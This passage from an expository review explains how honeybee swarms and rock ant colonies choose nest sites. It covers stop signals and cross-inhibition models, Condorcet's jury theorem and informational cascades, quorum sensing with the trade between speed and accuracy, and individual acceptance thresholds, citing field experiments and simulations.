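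Reina and colleagues therefore varied the two kinds of behaviour separately, multiplying the rates of discovery and abandonment by one constant and the rates of dancing and stop signalling by another. The ratio of the second constant to the first, r, measures how much scouts influence one another relative to how much they act alone. In this version, stop signalling also increases with the value of the signaller's site, whereas Pais and colleagues kept it fixed.

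With three or more equal sites, r has two thresholds. Above the lower one a decision is possible, but the swarm can also stay deadlocked, depending on chance and its starting point. Above the upper one, the deadlock is no longer stable. For sites of value 5, the formulas of Reina and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Equal sites | Decision possible above r = | Deadlock unstable above r = |
|---|---|---|
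| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 24 |

The upper threshold rises roughly with the square of the number of sites, so a swarm with many equal options would need a great deal of signalling to be sure of choosing one. But ties among many sites should be rare in a forest. Swarms more typically need to find one superior site among several lesser ones, and too much signalling makes that harder. If the best site is twice as good as the others, it is certain to win when r is low, but a much worse site can win when r is high if it gains an early lead by chance.

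Raising r gradually would help with both problems. Suppose there are three sites, the best of value 5 and the others 90 per cent as good. If r stays below about 2.1, the best site has the most scouts, but fewer than half of the total, which may be too few for a quorum. An inferior site may win if r starts above 2.1. If r starts low and then rises, the best site's early lead grows large enough for a decision. Scouts could raise r by each signalling more as time passed.

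Some field observations fit this idea. Reina and colleagues cite reports that recruitment falls over time when the choice is easy and rises overall when it is hard, such as when there are five equally good sites. They leave open whether their model can reproduce those patterns.

### Newer models and a test with robots

Real dancers usually need several stop signals before they quit, whereas the basic equations give every signal the same effect. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, modeled scouts that barely respond to stop signals until the rival site's supporters make up a fairly large share of the swarm, such as 30 per cent. With two sites of quality 9 and 10, the simulated swarms reached stronger agreement faster. However, they chose the better site less reliably, because whichever group reached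 the threshold first could suppress the other, regardless of site quality. This mistake might matter little to a swarm when the sites are so similar.

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared direct switching with cross-inhibition in equations, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 small robots. The robots had to agree on one of two floor colours. Under direct switching, a robot copied the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that received a conflicting opinion first became uncommitted, and only uncommitted robots could be recruited.

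Direct switching reliably picked the better colour when the robots relied only on one another, but it often ended in deadlock when some updates came from elsewhere, such as a robot's own reading of the floor. Cross-inhibition produced faster and more united decisions over a wide range of these conditions. This result agrees with the bee equations, in which independent discovery keeps a tie in place. It supports the logic of the mechanism in noisy physical machines, but because the researchers programmed the rules, it is not evidence of how closely bees follow them.

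Groups could also break a tie without cross-inhibition. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2025), in *Symmetry breaking in collective decision-making through higher-order interactions*, modeled groups without stop signals. Two equal options could deadlock if supporters recruited only individually. The tie could break if pairs of supporters also recruited together, because the number of pairs grows with the square of a camp's size, which gives the larger camp a greater advantage than individual recruitment does. A swarm that settles on one of two identical boxes might therefore be using stop signals, a stronger response to several dancers at once, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record the dances each recruit followed and the stop signals each dancer received.

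## Independent assessment and Condorcet's jury theorem

Recruitment and stop signals amplify scouts' reports whether or not the reports are accurate. For a swarm to judge better than a single scout, the errors in those reports have to cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes the simplest way this can happen.

Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct one with the same probability p (the member's competence), which is greater than one half. The members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. The group takes a vote and adopts the majority's choice. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

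P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Condorcet's theorem is that P rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a majority of 3 is right about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. In a large group the share of correct votes is close to 60 per cent, which is enough to win. The same arithmetic works against a group of poor judges. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

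*Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two conclusions as controversial: that larger groups are more reliable, and that very large groups are practically infallible. Much of the dispute is about whether real voters meet the theorems' premises.

### How far scouts resemble jurors

Swarms usually have more than two options, but in a large vote the best option still wins if each voter is more likely to pick it than any other. A bigger difference from Condorcet's jury is that most scouts never compare options. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* (2020), most of the bees that visit any site visit only one. Such a scout is like a juror who hears one side of the case and reports how convincing it was. The comparison happens later, when scouts reporting different sites compete for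 recruits.

The scouts are fairly competent. In Seeley's 2007 pairings, the scout from the better box danced more 81 per cent of the time. But those boxes were very different, and the figure must be close to 50 per cent for two nearly equal cavities.

Scouts do not have equal votes, since longer dances win more recruits. Bose, Reina and Marshall (2017) note in *Collective decision-making* that a group does best when it gives more weight to its more accurate members. But the scouts that dance longer are the more enthusiastic ones, who are not necessarily better judges.

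The theorem also assumes that all the voters want the right answer. Scouts probably meet this assumption better than most human juries do, because a swarm has a single queen and all its members depend on the same home.

Independence is the theorem's most doubtful premise. Each scout inspects the site herself, so one bee's mistakes do not directly cause another's. But all scouts have similar senses and fly in the same weather. If a cavity floods after heavy rain, every scout that inspects it in a dry week may overrate it, and sending more scouts that week will not correct the error.

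Political theorists have the same worry about voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a revised theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Kao and Couzin (2014) reach a less favourable conclusion about large groups in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*. The table uses invented numbers to show how both results can arise. It gives the percentage of correct majority decisions when competence depends on circumstances that all the members share.

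| Competence of each member | 1 member | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 98 |
| 0.65 in nine situations out of ten, 0.15 in the tenth | 60 | 65 | 77 | 90 |
| 0.9 in six situations out of ten, 0.4 in the other four | 70 | 72 | 70 | 61 |

In the second row, a large group nearly always gets the one situation in ten that is misleading wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 90 per cent. In the third row, misleading situations are common but only mildly so. A single member decides correctly in 40 per cent of them by luck, whereas a group of 101 almost never does, and the best group size is three.

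Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in basic tension, and the example shows one form of this. Members' errors are independent only when the shared situation is held fixed, and in some situations the typical member is wrong more often than right.

Finally, no scout counts votes. *An associative account of collective learning* points out that explanations based on Condorcet's theorem treat a group decision as a simple average or majority, while animal groups often reach agreement through interaction and feedback. In a swarm, early dances affect which sites later scouts inspect. This influence could help the swarm concentrate on the best site, or it could spread an early mistake.

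### A swarm with adjustable scouts

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built a simulation that separates these two effects. It has 200 scouts and five sites, of quality 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. Three parameters control the scouts:

- λ is the weight that scouts give to dances when they choose a site to visit. At 0 they ignore dances, and at 1 they rely on them completely.
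- μ is the probability that a scout copies, meaning that her dance does not depend on the quality of the site.
- σ is the amount of noise in each scout's judgement.

In each time period, a scout that is not already dancing takes up site j with probability

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

where πⱼ is her chance of finding the site unaided (5 per cent for each site) and fⱼ is the share of all scouts dancing for it. If she inspects the site, she then dances for a time equal to its quality multiplied by a random error.

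These scouts are poor at telling the best site from the second best. In the low-noise setting (σ = 0.2), a scout back from the best site dances longer than one back from the second best only about 65 per cent of the time. With σ at 1, this falls to about 53 per cent, which is close to chance.

List and colleagues ran each setting 250 times, with no copying, and counted the dancers after 300 periods. Under their strict criterion, a site wins if it has more than twice as many dancers as any rival and more than a fifth of all scouts are dancing. Under the loose criterion, it only needs more dancers than any other site.

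| Weight on dances (λ) | Noise (σ) | Best site wins, strict | Another site wins, strict | No winner, strict | Best site wins, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 246 | 0 | 4 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 199 | 5 | 46 | 237 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 104 | 0 | 146 | 226 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 155 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11 | 1 | 238 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 243 | 190 |

When scouts paid little attention to dances, they usually failed to reach a decision rather than choosing a bad site. With λ at 0.2 and little noise, the best site won only 11 runs by the strict criterion, but another site won just one. By the loose criterion, the best site was ahead in 176 runs. The scouts' reports favoured the best site, but they had too little effect on where other scouts went.

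When scouts follow dances, positive feedback magnifies small differences in site quality. Dances for a site of quality 10 last about 11 per cent longer than those for a site of quality 9, so the better site would have about 11 per cent more dancers if scouts ignored dances. Leaving chance aside, the model's rules imply that the best site ends up with about 1.25 times as many dancers as the second best when λ is 0.2, twice as many when it is 0.5 and seven times as many when it is 0.8. This explains the middle rows of the table. When λ is 0.5, the expected lead is almost exactly the minimum needed to meet the strict criterion, so whether a run meets it depends on chance.

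The model succeeded in 199 of 250 runs with very noisy scouts, which is impressive but slightly overstates its tolerance of noise. Errors in the model are multiplicative, so doubling a dance adds more time than halving it removes. Noisy scouts therefore dance about 1.6 times as long on average as accurate ones, and comparing the two does not isolate the effect of noise.

Copying has a much worse effect. List and colleagues kept λ at 0.8 but set μ to 1, so that scouts joined dances without checking the sites. In the run they show, support suddenly concentrated on the site of quality 5, the second worst. Another run could have settled on any of the five sites, because the process no longer depended on quality. In simulations with intermediate values of μ, the best site won consistently as long as copying was not too common.

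Economists call it an informational cascade when people follow those before them instead of using their own information. A large following may then rest on very little evidence. List and colleagues give the example of a street of unfamiliar restaurants. A newcomer picks the fullest one, assuming that the other diners chose it for its food. If they all reasoned the same way, everyone may end up in the worst restaurant. If a hundred diners copied the first two, only two judgments were independent, so Condorcet's theorem applies to them as a jury of two.

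Scouts in a swarm need to help one another find sites but judge each site for themselves. Dances influence where a scout looks, and what she finds there determines how long she dances. The sites with the most support therefore get the most scrutiny. If one scout dances too long for a poor cavity, she sends several others to inspect it, and most of them come back less impressed. Some searching must also happen without guidance from dances. If λ were exactly 1, the simulated scouts would visit only sites that already had dancers, and the search would never begin because no site has dancers at the start.

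Real scouts seem much closer to inspecting than to copying. In the 2007 trials, visitors to the mediocre box danced less readily than visitors to the good one, which pure copying would not explain.

Other bees may not need to check nest sites as much. The red dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, nests in the open, so it does not have to find a cavity. Schaerf, Myerscough and colleagues (2011), in *Inaccurate and unverified information in decision making*, modeled its swarms and found that they were less able to agree when suitable sites covered only a small area than when such sites were abundant.

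### When a majority is the wrong threshold

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike, but a decision about whether to accept a site can go wrong in two ways. A swarm can accept a bad site (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that once the two error rates differ, a simple majority is often the wrong rule. They consider a group that acts when the share of members in favour reaches a quorum q. Large groups avoid both errors if

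false-positive rate < q < true-positive rate

where the rates are those of a single member. In a large group, the share in favour will be close to one rate or the other, depending on the true state of the world, and a quorum between them tells the two states apart. A simple majority does this only if one half happens to lie between the rates.

The 2007 nest-box figures give a rough example if each dance is treated as a vote that a site is good. About 80 per cent of visitors voted for the good box and about 50 per cent for the mediocre one. Under a simple majority rule, the mediocre box would pass about half the time, however many scouts voted. With a 65 per cent quorum and 20 scouts voting independently on each box, the good box would pass 97 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 13 per cent. With 100 scouts, the good box would pass more than 99.9 per cent of the time and the mediocre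 one 0.2 per cent. Pooling votes reduces both the chance of rejecting the good box and the chance of accepting the mediocre one, which a single scout cannot do by becoming stricter or more lenient. Bose and colleagues credit this result to Max Wolf and colleagues (2013).

Whether the quorum should be above or below one half depends on how cautious the individuals are. When false positives are harmful or good options are rare, a sensible individual says yes only on strong evidence. Fewer than half may then say yes even when yes is correct, so the group needs a quorum below one half. When missing a good option is the greater danger, individuals say yes readily, so the group needs a quorum above one half.

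In one case that Marshall and colleagues simulate, yes is the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, and a false positive is penalised ten times as heavily as a false negative. Their settings imply that a cautious individual says yes about 17 per cent of the time when yes is correct and 2.5 per cent when it is not, and so is right only about 41 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, a large group of such individuals always says no and is therefore right 30 per cent of the time, whereas Condorcet's theorem would predict that it is nearly always wrong. If a quorum of 3.5 per cent is enough for the group to say yes, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

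Fish provide some field evidence for pooling of this kind. Humboldt University's *to spray or not to spray* describes a study of wild shoals that dive when birds attack. Larger shoals responded to more of the real attacks, but no more often to harmless flybys. If one fish could set off the whole shoal, false alarms should have become more common as shoals grew. The fish therefore probably need some agreement before they dive. However, false alarms did not become rarer in larger shoals, as they would have with an ideal quorum.

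The theory applies less directly to nest-hunting insects. Its quorum is a fraction of independent votes, whereas bees and ants respond to the number of nestmates at a site, many of them brought there by recruitment. The formula therefore cannot predict how many bees a swarm should require for a quorum.

### Do larger swarms choose better?

If scouts are like jurors, a larger swarm should choose more accurately. Schaerf, Makinson and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do small swarms have an advantage when house hunting?*, using a simulation in which larger swarms send out more scouts. When one of two sites became available later, larger swarms chose the better site less often, probably because a large swarm builds up support for its first find more quickly, which leaves less time for a later and better one to catch up. When there were many sites, all available from the start, which Schaerf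 and colleagues consider the more realistic case, larger swarms chose more accurately.

They also watched 8 small and 8 large artificial swarms in New South Wales, and the large ones committed more scouts to the search. A preliminary analysis of dances suggested that large swarms also found and advertised sites faster, but it covered only two small swarms and one large one. These results support the model's assumptions about scouting, but they do not show that large swarms end up in better homes.

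In the simulation, larger swarms did better because they found sites sooner, which differs from the advantage in Condorcet's theorem. The theorem predicts little further gain at this scale unless the choice is very close. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote of 301 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Jeanson and colleagues also note that accuracy usually rises with group size and then levels off. But even in a swarm with hundreds of scouts, only one or two may have seen a particular site. The swarm that failed on Appledore Island, where neither discoverer of the better box danced, might have succeeded if it had been large enough for a third scout to find the box.

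## Quorum sensing and the trade between speed and accuracy

Rock ants and honeybees both switch from deliberating to moving when enough nestmates have gathered at one nest site. Requiring more nestmates allows more inspections before the colony commits, but it also leaves the colony longer in a ruined nest or on an exposed branch.

### The steps of an emigration

Researchers house rock ants in a thin cavity between two microscope slides and start an emigration by removing the upper slide. Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002) report in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* that only about a third of the workers ever recruit. The rest stay where they are until another ant picks them up.

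After a scout inspects and accepts a site, she leads tandem runs there, though she waits longer before starting if the site is poor. Once the quorum is reached, scouts switch to carrying nestmates, which is about three times as fast as tandem running. In *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues (2005) describe this sequence as graded commitment.

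O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2016), in *Migration control*, timed these steps in colonies whose old nest was poor but intact. With an excellent new nest 10 centimetres away, on average scouts found it after 12 minutes, led the first tandem run after 33 and began carrying after 69. With the nest 30 centimetres away, the times were 14, 58 and 116 minutes. In both cases, about half of the time before carrying began came after the first tandem run, as ants accumulated in the new nest.

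To show that the number of ants in a nest triggers the switch from tandem runs to carrying, Pratt and colleagues offered colonies a single nest and varied that number. Scouts led tandem runs when the nest was fairly empty and carried nestmates once it held roughly 9 to 17 ants. In *Moving targets*, Franks, Hooper and colleagues (2007) give a typical figure of 12 and point out that a single scout is unlikely to have led that many ants to the site. A quorum therefore usually means that several ants have found the nest acceptable.

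### How an ant detects a quorum

Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, found that scouts rely on how often they bump into nestmates, so they do not need to count them. In a large nest, where ants meet less often, scouts started carrying nestmates only at a higher population than in a small nest. If encounters depended only on crowding, doubling the floor area would double the quorum.

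A scout needs time to detect a quorum because a few chance encounters are weak evidence that a site is crowded. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* gives a time of about two minutes. Pratt's results fit a model in which each encounter slightly revises the scout's estimate of whether the site has reached its quorum. After her first carrying trip, the scout makes shorter visits and no longer responds to the number of ants inside. When Pratt removed the ants from a new nest at this stage, scouts kept carrying nestmates to it.

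Quorum rules vary within the genus. In *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, Pratt (2005) found that quorum size in this related species depends on the individual scout's experience, although the scout again needs direct contact with nestmates to detect a quorum.

The chance that a scout starts carrying rises steeply around the quorum. Modellers often write it as

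P = Xᵏ / (Xᵏ + Tᵏ)

where X is the number of nestmates in the new nest, T is the number at which the chance is one half, and k sets the steepness. Take T = 12 and, for illustration, k = 4. The chance is then 6 per cent with 6 nestmates present, 50 per cent with 12 and 94 per cent with 24. With k = 1, the figures would be 33, 50 and 67 per cent.

With a shallow quorum response, many scouts would start carrying nestmates to a site with little support, while others would keep leading tandem runs to a site with plenty of it. The colony could easily end up split between two nests. *Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) argues that a steep response lets a group stay together and choose the best option, and that changing the threshold lets the group favour speed or accuracy.

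### What a higher threshold achieves

*Polya's Bees* (Golman, Hagmann and Miller, 2013) uses a simple model to show how the threshold affects accuracy. Scouts return home at random times. Each scout returning from the better of two sites recruits two more, while each scout returning from the worse site recruits one. The colony chooses the site that first reaches the threshold number of scouts. The table gives the percentage chance of a correct choice under these rules for two starting positions.

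| Threshold | One scout at each site | One at the better site, three at the worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 24 |
| 20 | 83 | 53 |
| 100 | 92 | 77 |

With a low quorum threshold, the worse site often wins because its first few scouts happen to return early. A higher threshold allows more time for the better site's faster recruitment to take effect, and it helps most when the worse site has a head start. But the gains shrink as the threshold rises. With an even start, raising the threshold from 5 to 20 scouts adds 12 percentage points to accuracy, while raising it from 20 to 100 adds only 9.

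In the model, each doubling of a high threshold adds about the same delay, because every recruit becomes a recruiter. Real colonies, however, run out of recruits. If a third of the workers in a rock ant colony of 150 recruit, only about 50 ants are active, so they could never form a quorum of 100. Golman and colleagues also found that randomly interrupting recruitment usually made choices worse, but helped when the threshold was low and the worse site had an early lead. Bees that stop dancing for a site may help a swarm recover from a bad start in a similar way.

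Waiting longer does not always make a decision more accurate. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* simulated colonies with different proportions of scouts. In some settings, a larger proportion of scouts improved both speed and accuracy. The two traded off only for certain combinations of recruitment rates and quorum size, including low quorums.

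### Whether ants adjust the quorum

*Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (2003), by Nigel Franks, Anna Dornhaus and colleagues, provides the main evidence that colonies adjust their threshold. They compared rock ant colonies choosing a nest under benign and harsh conditions. In harsh conditions, the ants used lower quorums, which gave each scout's own assessment more weight. The colonies decided faster but more often chose a worse nest. They had found all the available nests before they began to move, so the errors came from misjudging nests rather than failing to find them.

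In *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making* (2006), Stephen Pratt and David Sumpter compared colonies of the ant *T. curvispinosus* that had to abandon a nest in a crisis with colonies that could look for a better home while their old nest was intact. Both followed the same steps, including a quorum, but the ants changed how readily they searched for and accepted sites. This made colonies faster in a crisis and more selective otherwise.

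The quorum is only one way to trade accuracy for speed, and it may not be the most powerful. *An agent-based model of nest-site selection in a mass-recruiting ant* simulated *Myrmecina nipponica*, an ant that combines pheromone trails with a quorum rule. In those simulations, the standard individual ants required before accepting a site affected speed and accuracy more than quorum size did.

Other experiments make it less clear how precisely ants adjust the quorum. O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues expected colonies to lower it when moving to a distant nest, because a long move exposes the ants and their brood for longer. They tested three groups of ten colonies and found no significant difference in the quorum as a share of colony size. Colonies moving to the distant nest instead led more tandem runs per worker. This is consistent with the 2003 result, since the old nests were intact and the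 ants had little reason to hurry. The groups could also have been too small to reveal a modest change.

Expressing the quorum as a share of colony size may also have made a real effect of distance harder to detect. *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (2006) reports that when researchers split colonies, the smaller groups lowered their quorum in proportion to their size. Among natural colonies, however, the quorum did not rise with size. The colonies in the distance experiment ranged from 45 to 397 workers. If their quorums were unrelated to size, dividing by size would have added a great deal of variation.

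Chan and colleagues found that acorn ants chose more accurately when the nests differed in more attributes, especially brightness, but took no longer to decide. This is compatible with a speed–accuracy trade-off, which describes how accuracy changes when a colony spends more or less time on the same choice. Nests that differ in more ways make the choice easier, so colonies can choose more accurately without changing the quorum.

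### When honeybee scouts start to pipe

About an hour or more before a swarm flies to its new home, scouts begin piping, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. Roughly ten minutes before take-off, the same scouts begin what Rittschof and Seeley (2008) call buzz-runs, pushing through the cluster while buzzing their wings in bursts.

Lindauer and later researchers thought that scouts started preparing the swarm for takeoff once all the dancers agreed on a site. But two of the 19 swarms Lindauer studied took off while their dancers were still divided. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, therefore tested whether scouts respond to agreement among dancers at the swarm or to a quorum at the site.

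The researchers took four artificial swarms of about 7,500 bees each to Appledore Island, where each swarm had two 27-litre nest boxes 250 metres away in different directions. Each box had a glass wall facing into a dark hut, so an observer could count the bees inside as well as outside. They counted the bees every five minutes, recorded the piping with microphones inside the cluster and filmed the dances.

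Piping started ten times across the four swarms, always with at least 10 bees at one of the boxes. Three of those times, the dancers were still divided. In the fourth swarm, nearly all the dances were for one box from the beginning, but the scouts did not pipe until about 20 bees were there. They stopped when the number fell to about 10 and started again when it recovered. In the third swarm, piping stopped twice when storm clouds gathered, although the chosen box was still full of scouts.

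These results ruled out the idea that scouts need agreement among the dancers, but they showed only a correlation with the number of scouts at the site. A follow-up experiment, published in 2004, varied how crowded the scouts were. The researchers tested four swarms twice each, once with a single nest box at a site and once with five identical boxes close together. The five boxes spread the scouts out without disturbing the rest of the decision process. Piping and take-off both began much later with five boxes, as expected if scouts wait for a quorum in one cavity.

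It is less certain how bees detect a quorum than how ants do. Scouts could use sight, since they are easy to see near the entrance of a site, where there is just enough light for a bee to fly. They could also use touch, since they often touch one another and some make buzz-runs over the walls.

Seeley and Visscher suggest that checking for agreement would be laborious, since each scout would have to sample dances all over the cluster. A single bee that kept dancing for a poor site could also delay the move. Meanwhile, the swarm would use up its food. Each bee carries about 30 to 40 milligrams of sugar solution, or only 225 to 300 grams for a swarm of 7,500.

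The disadvantage is that a swarm can take off before it has agreed. The third swarm did this on its second day, with many scouts still at both boxes. In the 20 minutes before take-off, dancers made 2,824 waggle runs for one box and 360 for the other. The airborne swarm divided around a building. Most bees set off towards the more popular box but stopped after about 40 metres, and about half the swarm soon resettled where it had started. Just over an hour after its first take-off, when one box had far more scouts than the other, the swarm flew again and reached that box.

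Seeley and Visscher knew of three swarms, including this one, that had taken off with their dancers strongly divided. All three split and failed to complete the move. Two succeeded later, but the third lost its queen. Such failures are probably rare because, when the first site reaches a quorum, most dancers usually favor it already and support for the other sites is fading.

### Late news and split colonies

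A colony that starts moving early may also learn of a better site too late. Franks and colleagues tested how often rock ants could switch nests after a move had begun. In one treatment, they added a good nest five minutes after a colony had started carrying to a mediocre one. In another, colonies started carrying to a dark, very attractive nest, and five minutes later the researchers removed the filter that darkened it, making it worse than the alternative. The table compares the results with those of colonies that had a mediocre and a good nest available throughout.

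| Treatment | Colonies | Chose the better nest | Chose the worse nest | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nests available throughout | 48 | 28 | 17 | 3 |
| Better nest added after carrying began | 36 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Chosen nest made worse after carrying began | 27 | 4 | 17 | 6 |

When the better nest appeared late, the share of colonies that ended up in it fell from 58 per cent to 28 per cent. Even so, ten colonies that had already begun moving to the first nest redirected their move to the better one. When the late nest was identical to the first, none of the 33 colonies moved into it completely, so the ten were not simply attracted to a new nest.

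Franks and colleagues conclude that colonies respond more readily when a better nest appears than when their chosen nest deteriorates. This would make sense if carriers pay little attention to a nest once they have accepted it, and Pratt found that they no longer respond to how many ants are in it. But the evidence for the difference is weak. Among colonies that did not split, 10 of 30 switched to the new nest and 4 of 21 abandoned the deteriorating one, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

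Late changes were also associated with more splits, which the researchers defined as at least one egg, larva or pupa in each nest after 24 hours. Splits occurred in 12 of the 33 colonies that received a second, identical nest, but in only 3 of the 48 given both a mediocre and a good nest from the start. A split is often temporary, because some *Temnothorax* colonies can reunite, and it can be part of a successful correction. When colonies had a poor nest nearby and a better one up to nine times as far away, they often began moving to both and later sent all traffic to the better one.

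The recruitment that brings a colony together can also hold it to a site that is no longer the best. *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants*, by Sasaki, Colling and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between consensus and flexibility. A colony can reduce the problem by learning about nearby sites before it has to move. In *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, colonies that had done this did better on speed, accuracy and cohesion.

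### Carrying out a quick decision

A low quorum speeds up the decision but can slow down the move that follows. Ants learn the route by following tandem runs but not by being carried. If a low quorum leads scouts to start carrying after only a few tandem runs, few ants know the way and each has more nestmates to carry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony has 120 ants and brood items to carry, one per five-minute round trip. Eight carriers need 15 trips each, or 75 minutes. Twenty carriers need six trips each, or 30 minutes. If gathering the extra 12 carriers takes 25 minutes, a colony that waits for the higher quorum still finishes 20 minutes sooner. It would also be less likely to choose badly.

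In *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* (2009), Franks's group studied reverse tandem runs, which some rock ants lead from the new nest back to the old one once carrying has begun. The experiments showed that these runs can recruit lost scouts as carriers and help keep the emigration fast. A colony can therefore commit to a new nest with few trained carriers and recruit more during the move.

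Mathematical modelling supports this explanation when the new nest is hard to find or few active ants remain in the old nest to follow forward tandem runs. Under either condition, the fastest strategy combines a low quorum with many reverse runs. This result assumes that only some workers ever become active, which researchers have not firmly established. The model also predicts more reverse runs in harsh conditions, where quorums are lower, but the 2003 experiments showed no significant increase.

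## Choosing the better nest without comparing nests

A rock ant colony that ends up in the better of two nests has in some sense compared them. The comparison could take place inside individual scouts that have visited both nests. It could also happen without any ant comparing anything, if the better nest simply wins more recruits. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* sets out three rules that scouts might follow:

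- Direct comparison: an ant that has visited both nests remembers how good they were and recruits only to the better one.
- Hesitation: an ant waits longer before recruiting to a poor nest, which gives the better nest a head start that positive feedback then magnifies.
- A personal threshold: each ant has her own fixed standard. If a nest meets it, she accepts the nest and starts recruiting. If not, she goes on searching and need not remember the nest at all.

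Experiments published in 2001 seemed to support the first two rules. When three colonies had a good and a poor nest at equal distances, 79 per cent of the active ants visited both, and 92 per cent of the ants that switched between nests recruited to the good one, as if they had compared the two. When six colonies had only one new nest at a time, ants in four of them took significantly longer to start recruiting to the poor nest than to the good one, which looks like hesitation.

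In 2009, Elva Robinson, Nigel Franks and two co-workers tested these explanations by tagging ants in nine colonies. They placed a poor nest 30 centimetres from the old one and a good nest 120 centimetres away. Hesitation should help little here, because the longer journey cancels the good nest's head start, yet colonies can still choose the distant nest. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed there without comparing it with another. Ants that found the poor nest first sometimes stayed and sometimes moved on. The time between finding a nest and leading the first tandem run to it did not differ significantly between the two nests.

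### How a threshold separates two nests

Robinson's group then built a model in which ants had thresholds but no memory of earlier nests. The thresholds vary around an average of 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The poor nest has a quality of 4 and the good nest 6. An ant also misjudges quality by a random error, again with a standard deviation of 1, which changes on every visit. She accepts a nest if

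quality + error > threshold

Together, the thresholds and errors have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The poor nest is one unit, or 0.71 standard deviations, below the average threshold, so its average chance of acceptance is 0.24 per visit. The good nest is one unit above the average threshold, so its chance is 0.76.

An ant that rejects a nest searches again and may find the other one. The table shows three ants with different thresholds, assuming that each visit is equally likely to be to either nest.

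| Ant's threshold | Accepts poor nest, per visit | Accepts good nest, per visit | Average visits before accepting one | Ends up with good nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 98% | 1.4 | 66% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 84% |
| 6 | 2% | 50% | 3.8 | 96% |

Across all thresholds, about 82 per cent of ants end up with the good nest. If the poor nest were closer and ants found it three times as often, 64 per cent would still end up with the good one. Each ant that accepts a nest can then recruit others, which apply their own thresholds when they arrive. The colony thus compares the nests through the number of ants that accept each one. If 20 committed ants are split roughly 16 to 4, the good nest is much more likely to reach a quorum first.

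The model also reproduces the evidence for the other two rules. In simulations of the 2001 experiment, 85 per cent of ants visited both nests and 98 per cent of those that switched recruited to the good one, although they could not remember or compare anything. They had rejected the poor nest, forgotten it and later accepted the good one.

The apparent hesitation over poor nests comes from offering ants one nest at a time. If every ant had the average probability of accepting each nest, she would need about 4.2 visits to accept a poor nest on its own and 1.3 to accept a good one. With both nests present, she would need two visits on average, whichever nest she accepted. In simulations, the delay appeared when ants encountered the nests separately and disappeared when they could find both.

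The model's numbers are arbitrary, and its match to the experiments depends on a large difference between the nests. The model shows that thresholds alone can produce the observed choices, but it doesn't show that ants use only thresholds.

### Which comparisons remain possible

Another experiment in the 2011 study tested whether individual ants follow a best-of-n rule, sampling several nests and returning to the best. Six colonies, with a total of 752 tagged ants, chose between one dark nest, which rock ants prefer, and two bright ones. The researchers looked for ants that had found the good nest and then a poor one on their own. If these ants were comparing nests, they should have gone back to the good nest more often than they went on to the third. Only 20 ants met this condition, and 11 of them went back while 9 went on. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share going back is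 about 32 to 77 per cent, so the ants may have a mild tendency to return but probably not a strong one.

Thirteen ants led tandem runs after finding a nest for themselves. The eight that found the good nest first had typically visited no other, while the five that found a poor nest first had typically visited two. If ants sampled several nests before choosing, the number they visited would not depend on the quality of the first.

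These results do not rule out a more limited comparison, in which an ant remembers the last nest and accepts the next one more readily if it is better. The researchers' model made almost the same predictions with this kind of memory, and they preferred the version without it because it was simpler.

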